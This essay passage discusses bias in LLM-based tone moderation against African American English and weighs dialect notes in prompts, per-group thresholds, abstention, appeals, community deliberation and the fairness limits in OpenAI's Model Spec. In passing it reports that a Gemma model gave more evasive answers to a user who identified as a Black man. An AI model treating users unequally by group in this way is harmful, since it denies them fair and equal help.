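Crowd workers called fewer AAE tweets offensive when they saw a note about dialect, but there is little direct evidence that adding a paragraph like this to a classifier's prompt helps it enforce tone rules. Naming Singapore in the prompt did not bring GPT-4 closer to Singaporean judgments, and the sentence that helped ShieldGemma recognise reclaimed slurs also made it more lenient toward real attacks.

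The note's content probably makes the difference. "In AAE, 'you been had it' means you have had it for a long time" explains the message, and a model can use it without forming a view of the writer. "The writer is probably Black" doesn't explain the words, and it can trigger whatever the model associates with the group, as when Gemma gave more evasive answers to a user who claimed to be a Black man.

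An operator who tries a note should test it on both put-downs and harmless messages in AAE. If the classifier lets both through more often, the note has only made it more lenient toward AAE.

### A different threshold for each group

If a classifier scores one group's acceptable messages too high, the operator can raise that group's threshold. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) showed how to choose such thresholds after training, without changing the classifier.

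In the audit where the classifier wrongly flagged 2% of group A's acceptable messages and 5% of B's, and missed 20% of the violations in both groups, the operator could raise B's threshold until only 2% of its acceptable messages are flagged. If B's scores for acceptable and rule-breaking messages follow two bell curves of the same width, this would raise B's miss rate to about 33%. Among B's 1,000 messages, wrong flags would fall from 49 to about 20, and missed violations would rise from 4 to about 7. The change is worthwhile if the operator considers one missed violation less bad than about eleven wrong flags.

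In *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) study decisions about detaining defendants before trial. For several definitions of fairness, they find that the best rule sets a separate threshold for each race. This creates an ethical problem because people with the same estimated risk are held to different standards. Many people would likewise object to a forum that allows one group to be ruder than another.

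That objection depends on the same score meaning the same thing for everyone. It didn't in the audit, where only 25% of the flags on B's messages were correct, compared with 45% for A. Raising B's threshold would increase its share of correct flags to about 40%, so the two groups would face more similar standards of evidence. The objection is much stronger when the scores are accurate for both groups and one of them really breaks the rule more often.

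The law can prohibit the method regardless. In 1991 the US Congress banned employers from using different cutoff scores by race on employment tests. The ban doesn't cover public forums, but it could apply to a company that scores job applicants' messages for tone. It is less clear how courts would treat a threshold that depends on a message's dialect rather than its writer's race.

The operator also has to guess who belongs to which group, and someone who learns of the lenient threshold could add a few AAE features to an insult. Fixing the scores seems better where the operator can do it.

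### Leaving unclear messages to people

Letting the classifier abstain on unclear messages lowered error rates in *Safety-Flag*, and the forum could handle the review work. At 68 flags per 1,000 messages, a moderator who spends a minute on each flag needs just over an hour.

Abstention works only if the classifier is unsure about the messages it gets wrong. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that letting a classifier abstain can raise its average accuracy while widening the gap between groups. This could happen with messages like the tease, which scores 0.80. A forum that reviews only scores between 0.40 and 0.70 would remove it without anyone reading it. For a tone norm, it is safer to have a person read every message before deleting it, whatever its score.

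Review can also be unequal. If a fifth of AAE messages wait four hours in a queue while nearly all other messages appear immediately, AAE speakers can't hold a conversation on the forum, even if moderators eventually approve everything they write.

Appeals catch errors that no reviewer would otherwise see. In its account of how it writes the Model Spec, OpenAI argues that fairness requires people to understand how AI treats them and to be able to question it. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest online platforms to handle complaints about removals, and it bars them from deciding those complaints by automated means alone. But appeals help only the people who file them. If one in ten of B's 49 wrongly flagged writers appeals, the operator learns of only about five errors. A low appeal rate doesn't prove that a classifier is accurate, because people may have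 given up on appealing.

Milder sanctions reduce the harm of the errors that remain. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2022), in *Reconsidering Tweets*, tested a prompt that asked Twitter users to reconsider a potentially offensive reply before sending it. Users who received the prompt posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than users who didn't. A wrong prompt delays the writer by a few seconds, which does far less harm than a wrong deletion. But a customer who sees "this may come across as rude" after every third message in AAE will conclude that the forum considers the dialect rude.

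### What a community loses

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that better classifiers wouldn't solve the whole problem. Their workshop paper contains no experiment. They draw on earlier research to examine what happens when a site puts its policy in a prompt and has a language model apply it, and they treat company-run platforms and self-governing communities separately.

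Part of the argument is technical. A prompt steers a model without guaranteeing its behaviour, and the developer's instructions outrank the operator's rule.

On company-run platforms, policy specialists test and adjust their guidelines with moderators and other experts, which builds a shared understanding of the rules. A prompt compresses all of this into one text written for a machine. In volunteer communities, moderators discuss hard cases, and those discussions change the rules as the community changes. Neumann and colleagues expect members who stop moderating to lose that expertise. They also expect communities to reword their guidelines to suit the model, and some moderators to keep the prompt secret so that users can't get around it. They conclude that a model should only assist people's decisions, because it can't be held responsible for its own, and that members should be able to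 contest decisions about their messages.

On the invented forum, two moderators might disagree about the tease, ask the friends, and agree that banter between regulars is fine. They wouldn't need to ask next time, and newcomers could read the discussion. A prompted classifier would remove the tease without that discussion, and nobody would learn that the rule was unclear.

Neumann and colleagues make the stronger argument about contestability, but they compare the prompt with moderation at its best. Many volunteer moderators are overworked, decide alone and explain little. Stack Overflow's staff agreed only modestly about which comments were unwelcoming. The prediction that communities will lose their expertise is plausible but untested. A classifier could lead to more deliberation if the operator had moderators discuss every case that two versions of the rule classify differently and add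 the outcome to a case library. Palla and colleagues suggest using such libraries to test prompts and recording every change to a prompt with the reason for it.

### Limits that developers set

Operators' rules are subject to the developer's. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec contained a root-level rule called "Uphold fairness", which no operator could override. When helping people make decisions, the model could not discriminate or show preference based on demographic details or protected traits, unless the law or the context required it. It also had to apply the same standards to similar situations. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the model to score the same geometry proof twice, first under the name Mike and then under the name Maria, and the scores must match.

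A tone norm that was stricter with Maria than with Mike would break this rule. On a literal reading, the norm "Remove messages that are rude or condescending" would not break it, because it names no trait and the classifier may know nothing about the writer. The example also changes only the name on the proof, whereas the two versions of the tease differ in their wording.

The rule could be read more broadly, because it also required the model to ignore irrelevant details. If dialect is irrelevant to whether a message is rude, a model that flags the tease in one dialect but not in the other has broken the rule. The literal reading seems to fit the text better, since the rule did not mention neutral policies that affect groups unequally. Even under the broader reading, the rule would apply only to OpenAI's models.

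Discrimination law addresses unequal effects more directly. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court held that a neutral job requirement can be unlawful if it disproportionately excludes Black workers and is not related to the job. That reasoning could apply to a tone classifier whose flags count against employees, but it does not obviously apply to one that moderates a public forum. The European Union's Race Equality Directive also covers indirect discrimination in access to goods and services, so a company that uses a tone classifier in customer support may face more legal risk there.

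OpenAI replaced the 2025 Model Spec on October 29, 2026, announcing the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules are still defaults that operators and users can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged.

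Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance, and that style should now adapt to what people prefer. Operators who relied on the old guideline against condescension should therefore write their own. The new edition of the Model Spec also includes a default to follow relevant social norms but doesn't specify whose norms are relevant. The two friends and a newcomer reading their thread would judge the tease differently, so an operator who wants the friends' judgment to count has to write that into the rule.
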